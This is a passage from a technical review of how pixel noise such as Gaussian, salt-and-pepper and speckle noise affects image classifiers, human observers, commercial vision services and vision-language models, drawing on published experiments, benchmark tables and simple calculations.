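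Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

### Predictions for salt-and-pepper and speckle noise

When the decision boundary is flat and many pixels contribute to the decision, the distribution of the noise hardly matters, because the sum of the weighted pixel changes is approximately Gaussian even if the individual changes are not. On a mid-grey picture, salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1 should therefore do as much damage as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.16, which has the same root-mean-square change.

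The frequency explanation leads to nearly the same prediction. Independent changes with mean 0 spread their energy evenly over all frequencies on average, even if some pixels change more than others. This applies to speckle and, apart from the loss of contrast, to salt-and-pepper noise. So neither explanation gives a reason for salt-and-pepper or speckle noise to be especially hard at equal strength.

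The output of rectification and pooling does depend on the shape of the noise distribution. The next table gives the average output after rectification and pooling for Gaussian noise and for salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.1, both on a mid-grey area. Both have standard deviation s after the two-pixel edge filter, and the averages assume that the pooled values are independent.

| Values pooled | Gaussian | Salt-and-pepper |
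|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.40s | 0.21s |
| 4 | 1.05s | 0.74s |
| 16 | 1.77s | 1.85s |

Without pooling, salt-and-pepper noise causes about half the shift that Gaussian noise does, because it leaves most of the outputs at 0. Pooling over larger areas picks out the rare extreme values, and with pooling over 16 values, salt-and-pepper noise causes the larger shift. At equal strength, salt-and-pepper noise might therefore be harder than Gaussian noise for networks that pool over wide areas and easier for those that pool little.

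The experiments support the flat-boundary prediction when noise distributions differ mildly, but not when they differ greatly. Gaussian and uniform noise of equal length were equally hard for Rusak and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, but noise from their trained generator fooled the network at less than half that length. However, the generator's filters can make a pixel's three colour values change together, so the shape of the distribution may not be the only cause of this difference.

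*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the flat-boundary calculation to other noise distributions. Its model of salt-and-pepper noise limits the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels, which produces many small changes and a few large ones. The calculation accurately predicted how much of this noise VGG-19 tolerated on 200 ImageNet images. This is good evidence for the flat-boundary geometry, but it applies only loosely to real salt-and-pepper noise because the model differs from it substantially.

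Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that impulse noise differs from speckle in some way that their frequency profiles do not show. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter raised accuracy by similar amounts on both, from 54.3% to 60.0% on impulse noise and from 70.4% to 75.0% on speckle, as the similar profiles would predict. But AutoAugment, which trains models on a varied mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy by 31 points on impulse noise and only 11 on speckle.

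Batch normalisation uses a single mean and standard deviation per channel for the whole image, while speckle disturbs bright regions and spares dark ones. Re-estimating these statistics should therefore help less with speckle than with Gaussian noise. Schneider and colleagues did not see this pattern in their results. Re-estimation recovered about a third of the loss for speckle and slightly less for the other noises. However, speckle was also milder than the other noises in that comparison, which could hide a small difference.

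The filter formula predicts that speckle does the most harm when the bright pixels are the informative ones. Franceschi and colleagues tested something similar by adding Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet pictures, with variance proportional to brightness. VGG-19 mostly tolerated as much noise as the flat-boundary calculation predicted, but it tolerated more on pictures with many white pixels. The researchers suggest that white pixels often belong to the background. If so, speckle should be harder for a network when a bright object is on a dark background than when a dark object is on a bright one. Researchers could check this by sorting speckled test photographs by the brightness of the object and its background.

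## Measurements of features inside networks and brains

Accuracy on noisy pictures measures how often a network fails, but not which of its features fail. To identify those features, researchers record the outputs of individual layers for the same photograph with and without noise, compare those outputs with activity in the human brain, or make pictures in which different features suggest different labels. These experiments measure how much a response changed or which label the network gave. Claims that a network "relies on texture" or "cannot average out noise" are inferences from these measurements, which are often consistent with other explanations.

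### Filter responses in VGG-16

A little noise made VGG-16 classify a picture of a Persian cat as a "chow-chow". Dodge and Karam plotted the filter outputs for that picture in the network's first and last convolutional layers. The noise caused many extra responses in the first layer. The last layer's responses looked less noisy but were very different from those to the clean picture. Blur also changed the last layer's responses a great deal, though it hardly changed the first layer's.

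The filter formula predicts the effect on the first layer, because fine edge filters pick up a lot of noise relative to their signal. The last layer is more informative, because its response still differed from the original even though the layers in between had removed most of the grain. False edges may have combined into patterns that later filters detect, or rectification may have shifted the outputs in a common direction, but plots of one photograph can't show which.

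As noise increased in Dodge and Karam's tests, AlexNet and VGG-CNN-S, which have five convolutional layers each, lost accuracy faster than VGG-16, which has 13, and GoogLeNet, which has 21. The researchers suggest that deeper networks have more room to learn features that noise does not affect. Their plots give this little support, since VGG-16's last-layer responses changed a lot. The four networks also differ in the size and arrangement of their filters, so depth is only one possible explanation for the difference in accuracy.

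### Downsampling with wavelets

Each time a network halves the width and height of its feature maps, it keeps one value where there were four. Max pooling keeps the largest, and a strided convolution computes its filter only at every second position. Signal-processing engineers normally remove fine detail before discarding samples, because detail too fine for the smaller grid otherwise reappears as false coarse structure, an effect called aliasing. Pixel noise contains a lot of this fine detail.

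Li, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification*, replaced these steps with a wavelet transform, which splits a map into one coarse map and three maps of fine detail, each half as wide and half as high. Their networks, called WaveCNets, pass on the coarse map and drop the other three. With the simplest wavelet, named after Haar, a block of four values a, b, c and d becomes

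coarse value = (a + b + c + d) / 2.

If all four values are 0.1 and noise raises one of them to 0.9, the output of max pooling increases by a factor of nine, from 0.1 to 0.9, while the output of the Haar step increases by a factor of three, from 0.2 to 0.6.

The extended version of the paper, *WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021), lists results for six networks and ten wavelets. The noise error in the table is the average corruption error for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. (DenseNet-121 is a network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly.)

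| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, Haar | Noise error, ordinary | Noise error, Haar | Noise error, all ten wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 73.4% | 74.1% | 87.6 | 87.4 | 85.6 to 93.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 89.0 | 80.9 | 80.4 to 86.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 74.4% | 83.1 | 76.6 | 72.7 to 82.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 76.9% | 81.3 | 78.5 | 72.1 to 79.8 |
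| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 78.2% | 75.3 | 70.5 | 65.1 to 78.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.7% | 75.3% | 82.3 | 78.3 | 76.0 to 84.4 |

The Haar wavelet lowered the noise error of every network except VGG-16 by 3 to 8 points. Better clean accuracy does not explain the drop, because with the longest of the ten filters, ResNet-18 became less accurate on clean pictures (68.7%) but its noise error still fell, to 86.6.

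The best result for each network probably overstates the benefit. For ResNet-34, three wavelets of increasing filter length gave noise errors of 79.0, 73.2 and 82.0, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the filter.

In the five networks that benefited, the Haar wavelet helped most with impulse noise. In ResNet-18, for example, the corruption error fell by 10 points for impulse noise and 6.5 for Gaussian noise. Averaging dilutes isolated extreme values, so we would expect this pattern if ordinary downsampling passes them on.

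VGG-16 gained almost nothing from the wavelets, and seven of the ten made it worse. Li and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 may simply be a poor design for noise. VGG-16 shrinks its feature maps only by max pooling, so its wavelet version has no max pooling left. Since noise still does about as much damage, max pooling cannot be the main cause of noise sensitivity in this network, despite the example of the row of ten pixels. ResNets shrink their maps mostly by strided convolution, and much of their gain may come from replacing that step. But Kim and colleagues improved ResNet-50 by changing only its max pooling, so the effect of max pooling may depend on the network's design.

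Li and colleagues also tried using a wavelet to remove noise from the picture before it entered the network. This lowered the noise error of the ordinary ResNet-18 by only 1.2 points, compared with 8.1 for Haar downsampling inside the network. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter in front of ResNet-50 had similarly modest effects.

To explain the gains, they show single-channel outputs in which the outline of a vase disappears under noise in the ordinary ResNet-18 but survives in the wavelet version. They infer that ordinary downsampling breaks up the structure of objects. The pictures are selected examples that illustrate the idea well, but the error rates are better evidence that something in the downsampling matters.

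### Noise thresholds of people and networks

If networks are bad at averaging out noise, they should have particular trouble with noise that averaging removes. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) tested this on 20 people and eight networks with standard training, including AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The test used 800 photographs in 16 categories and added either Gaussian noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, or correlated noise. The correlated noise had the same mix of spatial frequencies as a natural picture, with every wave shifted to a random position. Its neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so averaging over a small area does little to remove it.

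The strength of the picture is given by

r = signal / (signal + noise),

which runs from 0 to 1 like the w in Jang and Tong's mixtures. The threshold is the r at which an observer is right half the time. The amount of noise per unit of signal at that point is (1 − r)/r.

| Observer | Threshold, pixel noise | Noise per unit of signal | Threshold, correlated noise | Noise per unit of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
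| People | 0.255 | 2.9 | 0.315 | 2.2 |
| Networks | 0.535 | 0.87 | 0.446 | 1.24 |

People tolerated 3.4 times as much pixel noise as the networks did, but only about 1.8 times as much correlated noise. The figure for pixel noise is close to the lower end of the range in the Tübingen experiment with uniform noise. People found correlated noise harder than pixel noise, while the reverse was true for seven of the eight networks.

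This reversal is more informative than the size of the gap, because a network that was just worse than people at everything would still have the same order of difficulty. Jang and colleagues infer that standard networks fail to combine information over larger areas in pixel noise. People do combine it, although some of the averaging may happen in the optics of the eye.

The result also shows that, relative to human difficulty, independent Gaussian pixel noise is especially hard for these networks compared with correlated noise. Comparable evidence for speckle is missing.

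VGG-19 can learn to handle noise better without changes to its architecture. Jang and colleagues first trained it at a single noise level, which improved its accuracy on noisy pictures but lowered it on clean ones. Adding clean pictures to the training prevented this loss. A version trained on both kinds of noise and on clean pictures had lower thresholds than all 20 people, and pixel noise was now the easier kind for it, as it is for people. Training on Gaussian noise alone helped considerably with salt-and-pepper noise but little with correlated noise. The version trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes was also more accurate than the standard network on 102 photographs of vehicles in bad weather.

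A second experiment compared people and VGG-19 picture by picture. Twenty people viewed the 800 photographs with the fading-noise procedure that Jang and Tong later reused. The average human threshold for each photograph had a correlation of 0.24 with the threshold of a standard VGG-19 and 0.53 with that of the noise-trained version. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in common, about 6% and 28%. The average thresholds of two randomly chosen halves of the human group had a correlation of 0.94, or 88% of variation in common, though two individuals would agree less. Noise training therefore made the network's thresholds more similar to people's, but left most of the variation between pictures unexplained.

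Jang and colleagues also compared the parts of the pictures that people marked as helpful with maps of the pixels that contributed most to the network's answer. Both versions of VGG-19 matched people fairly well on nearly clean pictures, but only the noise-trained version did so in noise. In a commentary on the experiments, *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, Thompson (2021) notes that several researchers doubt whether such maps show what a network uses, but suggests that the maps' agreement with the human marks is indirect evidence in their favour.

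### Noise from layer to layer

To see where VGG-19 goes wrong, Jang and colleagues correlated each layer's response to a clean picture with its response to the same picture with noise added. They defined the layer's threshold as the r at which this correlation reached 0.5. A layer with a low threshold keeps its response in heavy noise.

In the standard network, the threshold for pixel noise rose by an average of 0.008 per layer, or about 0.14 from the first layer to the nineteenth, so the disturbance grew as it passed through the network. After noise training, the threshold fell by 0.017 per layer, or about 0.31 in all, as each layer removed some of the noise left by the previous one. For correlated noise, the noise-trained network's threshold stayed roughly constant, falling by only 0.002 per layer. This difference between pixel noise and correlated noise fits the idea that the network had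 learned to average over larger and larger areas.

The two versions of VGG-19 were almost equally sensitive to noise in the first few layers and diverged from about the fourth. Noise training hardly changed the weights in the first layer and the last two. It mainly changed layers 2 to 17, with somewhat larger changes in the later ones. The network learned to resist noise by using the same noisy edge responses differently, rather than by acquiring smoother filters at the input.

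In a ResNet-18 trained on clean pictures, Yang and colleagues similarly found that the share of features robust to Gaussian noise shrank from the early layers to the later ones. Their stability score does not divide by the size of the clean response, so a layer with larger values looks less robust even if its pattern is intact. Jang and colleagues' correlations do not depend on that size, and they also decline with depth.

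These measurements also explain Dodge and Karam's plots. Noise is most visible in the first layer because the responses there still show the picture in detail. Responses in later layers look smoother, but they differ more from the responses to the clean picture.

### Comparison with brain scans

Jang and colleagues then scanned the brains of eight people with a 7-tesla MRI scanner, which is stronger than most hospital machines and records activity in finer detail. The participants saw the same 16 photographs without noise, with pixel noise and with correlated noise, and judged whether the object in each was animate. Both kinds of noise had an r of 0.4. They were right at least 95% of the time in every condition.

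Jang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify an object's category from brain responses to clean pictures, then tested it on responses to noisy ones. In early visual areas, which respond to simple features such as edges, it was most accurate for clean pictures, less accurate for pixel noise and least accurate for correlated noise. In higher areas, which respond to whole objects, pixel noise did not significantly change its accuracy. This is consistent with the brain averaging over larger parts of the picture at each successive stage, but accuracy was lower overall in the higher areas, which makes a small loss harder to detect.

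The study compared brains with networks using representational similarity analysis. For each brain area, it calculated how similar the activity was for every pair of the 48 pictures, which gives 1,128 values. It did the same for each layer of VGG-19 and correlated the two sets of values. A high correlation means that pictures that produce similar activity in the brain area also tend to do so in the layer, even though neurons and filters have no one-to-one match.

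In layers 1 to 3, the standard and noise-trained networks fitted the brain data about equally well. From layer 4 on, the noise-trained network fitted better in both early and higher visual areas. The standard network had received the same amount of extra training on clean pictures of the 16 categories, so the amount of training does not explain the difference.

The better fit may still be only weak evidence of human-like object features. At r = 0.4, the signal was below the average threshold of standard networks for both kinds of noise, while people had almost no difficulty. Two thirds of the pictures were noisy, so the comparison was largely between a network that could still recognise the objects and one that could not. Any network that represented noisy and clean versions of a picture similarly would have had an advantage, whether or not it used human-like features. A fairer comparison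 would use a network that resists noise equally well for some other reason, such as training on billions of photographs.

Jang and colleagues suspect that people resist noise partly because of experience, and Tong and Jang later argued the same. Thompson considers the mechanism an open question and points out that two kinds of noise are too few to show whether networks generalise from one distortion to another as people do.

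### The texture-bias argument

None of these measurements identifies the object features that noise disrupts. The best-known proposal is that networks classify by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, make an argument with four steps:

1. Local texture is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs.
2. Networks trained on ImageNet therefore learn to rely on texture more than on overall shape.
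3. Noise easily distorts texture but leaves overall shape relatively stable.
4. Networks therefore fail in noise, while people, who rely on shape, do not.

The evidence for the first step is good. BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of a picture and cannot relate distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

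Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people and several networks classified them into the 16 Tübingen categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. This percentage, called shape bias, excludes the many answers that matched neither.

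The third step has the least direct support. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and their examples include a surface covered with many bottles. Such a texture can be coarse, while the outline of a knife can be thin and faint. Noise hides fine, faint detail first, so it does not always hide texture before shape.

To test the conclusion, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network under uniform noise and almost every other distortion they tested, though it hadn't been trained on any of them. Training on both the original and the repainted photographs lowered the mean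 corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, with improvements on all three noise types, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 74.6%.

The experiment shows that training on repainted photographs makes a network more robust, and that ResNet-50's design does not force it to rely on texture. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary downsampling may cause the texture bias, but ResNet-50 kept its downsampling and lost most of the bias. It is less certain that the shape bias caused the robustness. Repainting also covers every picture with random brush strokes, so the network learns to ignore irrelevant fine variation, much as it does in noise training. That could explain the robustness, with the shape bias as a side effect.

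The results for blur don't fit the argument well. Dodge and Karam guessed that networks are sensitive to blur because it removes texture. If so, the shape-trained network should have done better than the ordinary network on blurred images, but blur was the one distortion on which it did worse. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the sharp edges in paintings. Apparently, a network can prefer shape and still depend on fine detail.

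### Evidence against a general explanation

Among the three networks tested in both the texture experiment and the 2017 experiment with uniform noise of width 0.1, the stronger a network's shape bias, the more accuracy it lost in noise. If texture bias explained noise sensitivity, networks with a stronger shape bias should have lost less.

| Network | Shape bias | Points lost in noise |
|---|---|---|
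| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 50.7 |

Three networks of different designs prove little, since design could affect noise sensitivity in other ways. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training. It measures their shape bias and preferences for low or high spatial frequencies, then correlates these with accuracy on several groups of test images.

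Shape bias did not predict robustness across the 48 networks, and it correlated strongly and negatively with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among networks trained against adversarial perturbations, those with a medium shape bias did best. Gavrikov and Keuper cite a training method that increased shape bias without improving robustness to common corruptions, which is direct evidence against a causal link.

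A preference for low frequencies did not predict robustness across all the networks either, although the two were moderately positively correlated among networks without adversarial training. Surprisingly, networks that did better on pictures containing only high frequencies tended to be more robust, up to a point, though even the best network classified only 9% of these pictures correctly on average. Accuracy on these pictures measures how well a network can use fine detail when nothing else is available, not how much it depends on fine detail in a complete picture.

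Relying on shape also turned out to be different from relying on low frequencies. The network trained on repainted photographs had a higher shape bias than the ordinary ResNet-50 (0.81 versus 0.21) but kept less of its clean accuracy on pictures limited to low frequencies (56% versus 63%).

These results rule out texture bias as a sufficient explanation of robustness in general, but they are weaker evidence about noise. Gavrikov and Keuper's robustness score averages three benchmarks. One is ImageNet-C, where only 4 of the 19 corruptions are noise, and another consists of natural photographs that are hard to classify. Averaging could obscure a link between shape bias and robustness to noise.

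### Noise confined to frequency bands

An experimenter can test which spatial frequencies a network needs, rather than which it can use. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian et al., 2023) did this by adding noise limited to one frequency band at a time. An observer depends on only those bands where noise lowers its accuracy.

People depended on a frequency band one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. Earlier experiments had found the same width for recognising letters and simple striped patterns. The networks' band was two to four times as wide, so they were affected by noise at high and low frequencies that did not affect people.

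A wide frequency band lets in more noise. Suppose one observer uses waves that repeat 16 to 32 times across a picture 224 pixels wide, and another uses three octaves around the same centre, from 8 to 64. The first band contains about 5% of the energy of independent pixel noise and the second about 25%. If both observers weight all frequencies in their band equally, the second receives noise with 2.3 times the standard deviation. The wider band also contains more of the picture, but much of what it adds is high-frequency detail, where photographs have little energy and pixel noise has as much as at lower frequencies. A narrow band could therefore account for part of people's advantage with pixel noise.

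The properties of the band accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias across networks and 66% of the variation in robustness among adversarially trained networks. Subramanian and colleagues recommend looking for ways to narrow the band. However, adversarial training widened the band further in their networks while making them more robust to adversarial perturbations, so networks can gain that kind of robustness without a narrower band.

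Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the measurement on their 48 networks with more images and all 1,000 classes. The centre of the band did not predict any kind of robustness. Its width correlated with robustness, though with many exceptions, and they are inconsistent about whether the correlation was positive or negative.

In the conference presentation *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the frequency band a network relies on changes its robustness, which correlations like these can't show. They first examined networks trained to match recordings from the human visual system, a method that had already improved adversarial robustness. Networks matched to higher brain areas relied more on low frequencies and the human band, and less on high frequencies. They then trained other networks to have these preferences without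 using brain data, either by filtering the pictures or by adding noise to the unwanted bands. None of these other networks became more robust to adversarial perturbations.

Human-like frequency preferences therefore seem to occur alongside the robustness of brain-matched networks but not to cause it. Shao and colleagues tested only adversarial perturbations, so the result may not hold for random noise. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter removed most of the noise but helped only a little, even though the calculation suggests that a network that ignores most frequencies should at least avoid the noise in them.

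### Low-level cues and internet images

*What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?* (2025), a review in the *Annual Review of Vision Science*, concludes that networks learn relatively low-level cues that work extremely well on internet images but poorly on many other images that people classify easily. It draws on experiments in which networks failed when a few pixels or the background changed, but still succeeded when an image's patches were shuffled, which people find very disruptive. The success of BagNets fits this view, as does VGG-19's failure when salt-and-pepper noise replaced a tenth of the pixels.

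Failures on noisy images are better evidence that a network's learned cues are fragile than that they are low-level. Each layer receives its input from the one before, so a detector for complete shapes in the last layers would also fail if the early layers supplied it with false edges. The measurements in VGG-19 show that the effect of noise begins at the first layer and grows in later layers. A network could therefore fail on noisy images whether it uses texture, shape, or both. Telling these cases apart requires images in which the cues conflict or one is missing.

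The photographs must contain cues that survive noise, because networks trained on the same photographs with noise added recognise objects in images too noisy for people. Training on clean copies does little to favour those cues. Networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images match or beat adults on salt-and-pepper noise, so the review's conclusion describes networks trained on standard ImageNet better than those trained on these larger datasets.

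Robust networks may still use different cues from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took pairs of classifiers from a set of four adversarially robust ones, generated 1,008 pictures that the two in a pair labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be close to 50%, because a person who agreed with one classifier in a pair disagreed with the other, but no classifier agreed with people clearly more often than the rest. In a separate test without this constraint, 17 other robust networks agreed with people on 67.3% of judgements, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%.

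## Noise in deployed vision services and real sensors

A commercial vision service returns only its answers, so researchers can't record the outputs of every layer as they can with VGG-19. The company may filter, shrink or recompress an image before the network receives it, and may replace the network without notice. Tests can measure how often the service as a whole fails on noisy images, but they rarely identify which part is responsible.

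### Google's Cloud Vision service in 2017

On 7 April 2017, Hosseini and colleagues submitted pictures with impulse noise to the demonstration website of Google's Cloud Vision service, which labelled objects, found faces and read text. They raised the noise density until the service failed. On 100 ImageNet photographs, it failed at an average density of 0.1425, and it had failed on every photograph by 0.35. It labelled a teapot "biology" at 0.10 and an airplane "bird" at 0.20. On 40 portraits, it stopped finding the face at an average density of 0.238. Gaussian noise gave similar results.

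The share of pixels altered is higher than these densities, because the noise is applied to each colour channel separately. At the average density, p = 0.1425, about 37% of pixels have at least one altered channel, and at 0.35 about 73% do. The average density is between severities 3 and 4 for impulse noise in ImageNet-C.

The researchers stopped testing each picture at its first failure, so they measured a threshold for each picture, not the service's accuracy at each noise density. A picture that failed at 0.10 because of an unlucky draw of random noise might have passed at 0.15. They also relied on their own judgement that people could still recognise the objects, which is plausible for someone with time to look, but they did not test it with participants.

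They then filtered the noisy pictures before submitting them. In one example, the service labelled a clean photograph "mammal" (92% confidence) and "gazelle" (91%). With noise at p = 0.10, the labels became "ecosystem" and "leaf", and after filtering, "mammal" and "gazelle" returned with the same confidence. The root-mean-square difference between the filtered picture and the original was about 6 grey levels. By the same measure, noise of this density changes a picture whose pixel values are spread evenly from black to white by about 47 grey levels.

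Hosseini and colleagues report "mostly the same outputs" for filtered and original pictures, but give no count. They also knew which noise they had added and chose the filter to suit it, whereas a service would have to identify the noise in each picture. Still, the recovery after filtering shows that the noisy gazelle picture contained enough information for the service to label it correctly, though not which part of the service failed to use that information.

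They warn that a driverless car might misidentify objects in rain. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because raindrops and streaks cover many neighbouring pixels and a car does not rely on a website that labels photographs.

### Later tests of commercial services

Google's service has changed since the 2017 figures. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) notes that it had become more robust to altered inputs, although rotating a picture could still change its labels. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), Google's face detector handled the ImageNet-C noise types better than Microsoft's and Amazon's detectors did. Noise was among the hardest corruptions for Microsoft's detector.

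The 2021 researchers suggest that Google may have removed noise before analysing the picture. Different training photographs or a different network could produce the same advantage, and outsiders cannot tell from the detector's answers which explanation is correct.

### Vision-language models

Many current products use vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about a picture. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test. In September 2026, the researchers asked ten hosted models five questions about each of 680 computer-drawn diagrams, such as stacks of blocks, gears and clock faces. They added Gaussian noise at three strengths, using the same value in all three colour channels so that the grain was grey. Before the test, they checked sample pictures from every type of diagram and judged that a person could still read them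 at each strength.

| Model | No noise | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 34.4% |

Of the ten models, Claude Opus 5 lost the most accuracy, about 6 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost almost none. The strongest noise was between severities 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C. These losses are much smaller than the 46 points that VGG-16 lost to uniform noise of similar relative strength, but the tasks are very different. Diagrams have bold lines and flat colours, which survive noise better than fur or feathers. Accuracy also had less room to fall, because always giving the most common answer to each type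 of question would score about 34% on the full set of questions.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) provides the best evidence for photographs. It tested nine open-weight models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general benchmark, using 49 kinds of alteration. Noise was far from the most harmful. Enlarging the pictures sixfold by interpolation lowered scores by 26 to 34 points, while the strongest shot noise lowered them by about 5 points in the Qwen family and 13 in Gemma 3.

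Neither speckle nor salt-and-pepper noise was among the five most harmful alterations for any model on these questions. The fifth-place losses imply that no model lost more than 12.7 points to either noise. However, even the strongest settings were mild, at σ = 0.25 for speckle and p = 0.08 for salt-and-pepper. If the shot-noise setting is a photon count, as in ImageNet-C, shot noise changed a mid-grey pixel by 81 grey levels, compared with 32 for speckle and 36 for salt-and-pepper. Shot noise may therefore have done the most damage of the noise types simply because it was strongest.

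The models could also answer many questions without seeing the picture. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 47 points on average. Gemma's 13-point loss under shot noise is therefore more serious than it looks, because it is about 29% of the accuracy the model gained from the picture.

Noise also does moderate harm in other tests. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), noise at severity 5 lowered LLaVA's score on questions about photographs from 61.9 to 57.4. Extra training to clean up the model's internal image features reduced the loss from 4.5 points to 3.1. *MMDT* (2025) lists GPT-4V at 75% on identifying objects under Gaussian noise, but only 50% under either zoom blur or pixelation. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) found that general-purpose models classified corrupted images fairly well, though less accurately than specialised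 vision networks. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, but includes noise among those that affect them more.

The kind of mistake a classifier makes can matter as much as the number of mistakes. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) reports that salt noise, which adds only bright dots, made a model label more pictures as private. A service that blocks private pictures would then block too many. Hosseini and colleagues had worried about the opposite error, where a filter lets an inappropriate picture through because someone added noise to it.

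Noise probably does less harm now partly because networks have seen similar images in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noisy and blurred ones in LAION-400M, a collection of web images used for training. They then made six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Nineteen people saw each image for 2.5 seconds, over twelve times as long as in the earlier Tübingen experiments, yet the best networks matched or beat the best participants. Familiarity with the distortions cannot fully explain this result, so the best networks probably also have some more general robustness.

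### How real noise differs from the synthetic kind

Almost all of these tests add noise to finished pictures. In a camera, noise enters at the sensor, and the software then changes it along with the picture. Most sensors record only one colour at each position, and the software fills in the other two from neighbouring positions. A value filled in by averaging four neighbours has half as much noise as they do, and its noise is correlated with theirs. Noise reduction removes some of the grain and leaves soft blotches, and JPEG compression discards more of the fine detail.

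The camera also brightens dark tones, roughly by raising each sensor value to the power 1/2.2. This changes which parts of the picture are noisiest. Suppose the sensor counts 1,000 photons at full brightness and shot noise is the only noise.

| Sensor value | Noise at the sensor | Value in the finished picture | Noise in the finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.73 | 0.015 |

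The bright area has seven times as much noise as the dark one at the sensor, but slightly less in the finished picture. ImageNet-C adds shot noise to the finished picture, which would make the bright area about 2.4 times as noisy as the dark one. A network can therefore do well on synthetic shot noise but poorly on the shadows in a real night photograph, or the reverse.

Real speckle differs even more from its formula. In a single radar measurement of a rough surface, the standard deviation of the intensity equals its mean, which corresponds to σ = 1. The distribution is also lopsided, with many dark values and a few very bright ones. Radar engineers often average several measurements, and averaging L independent ones reduces σ to 1/√L. Ultrasound machines usually display the logarithm of the signal. Because log(x·m) = log x + log m, this turns multiplicative noise into additive noise that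 is about equally strong in bright and dark tissue.

The grain that neighbouring pixels share in radar and ultrasound images also makes averaging less effective. If n pixels have noise of standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has

standard deviation = σ · √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n].

Averaging nine pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to 0.33σ when the noise is independent, but only to 0.75σ when each pair of pixels has correlation ρ = 0.5. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, people had more trouble with correlated noise than with independent pixel noise, while most standard networks had less trouble with it. Tests with synthetic speckle that is independent between pixels may therefore exaggerate the gap between people and networks on real radar or ultrasound images, where speckle is correlated.

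### Why a median filter removes salt-and-pepper noise

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The example below is a nearly uniform grey patch in which noise has turned three of the nine pixels black or white. The central pixel was originally 119.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | 121 | 0 |
| 120 | 255 | 122 |
| 123 | 255 | 117 |

In order, the values are 0, 117, 118, 120, 121, 122, 123, 255 and 255. The fifth is 121, so the filter replaces the white centre with a value only 2 levels from the original. The average of the nine values is 137, which is 18 levels off, because the two white pixels raise it.

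The median filter works because sorting puts extreme values at the ends of the list, where their size does not affect the result. On a uniform patch, the filter leaves a black or white pixel only if at least five of the nine pixels in its window are black or at least five are white. At p = 0.2 this happens at about 0.2% of positions, so the filter removes 99% of the corrupted pixels. At p = 0.5 it happens at about 10% of positions.

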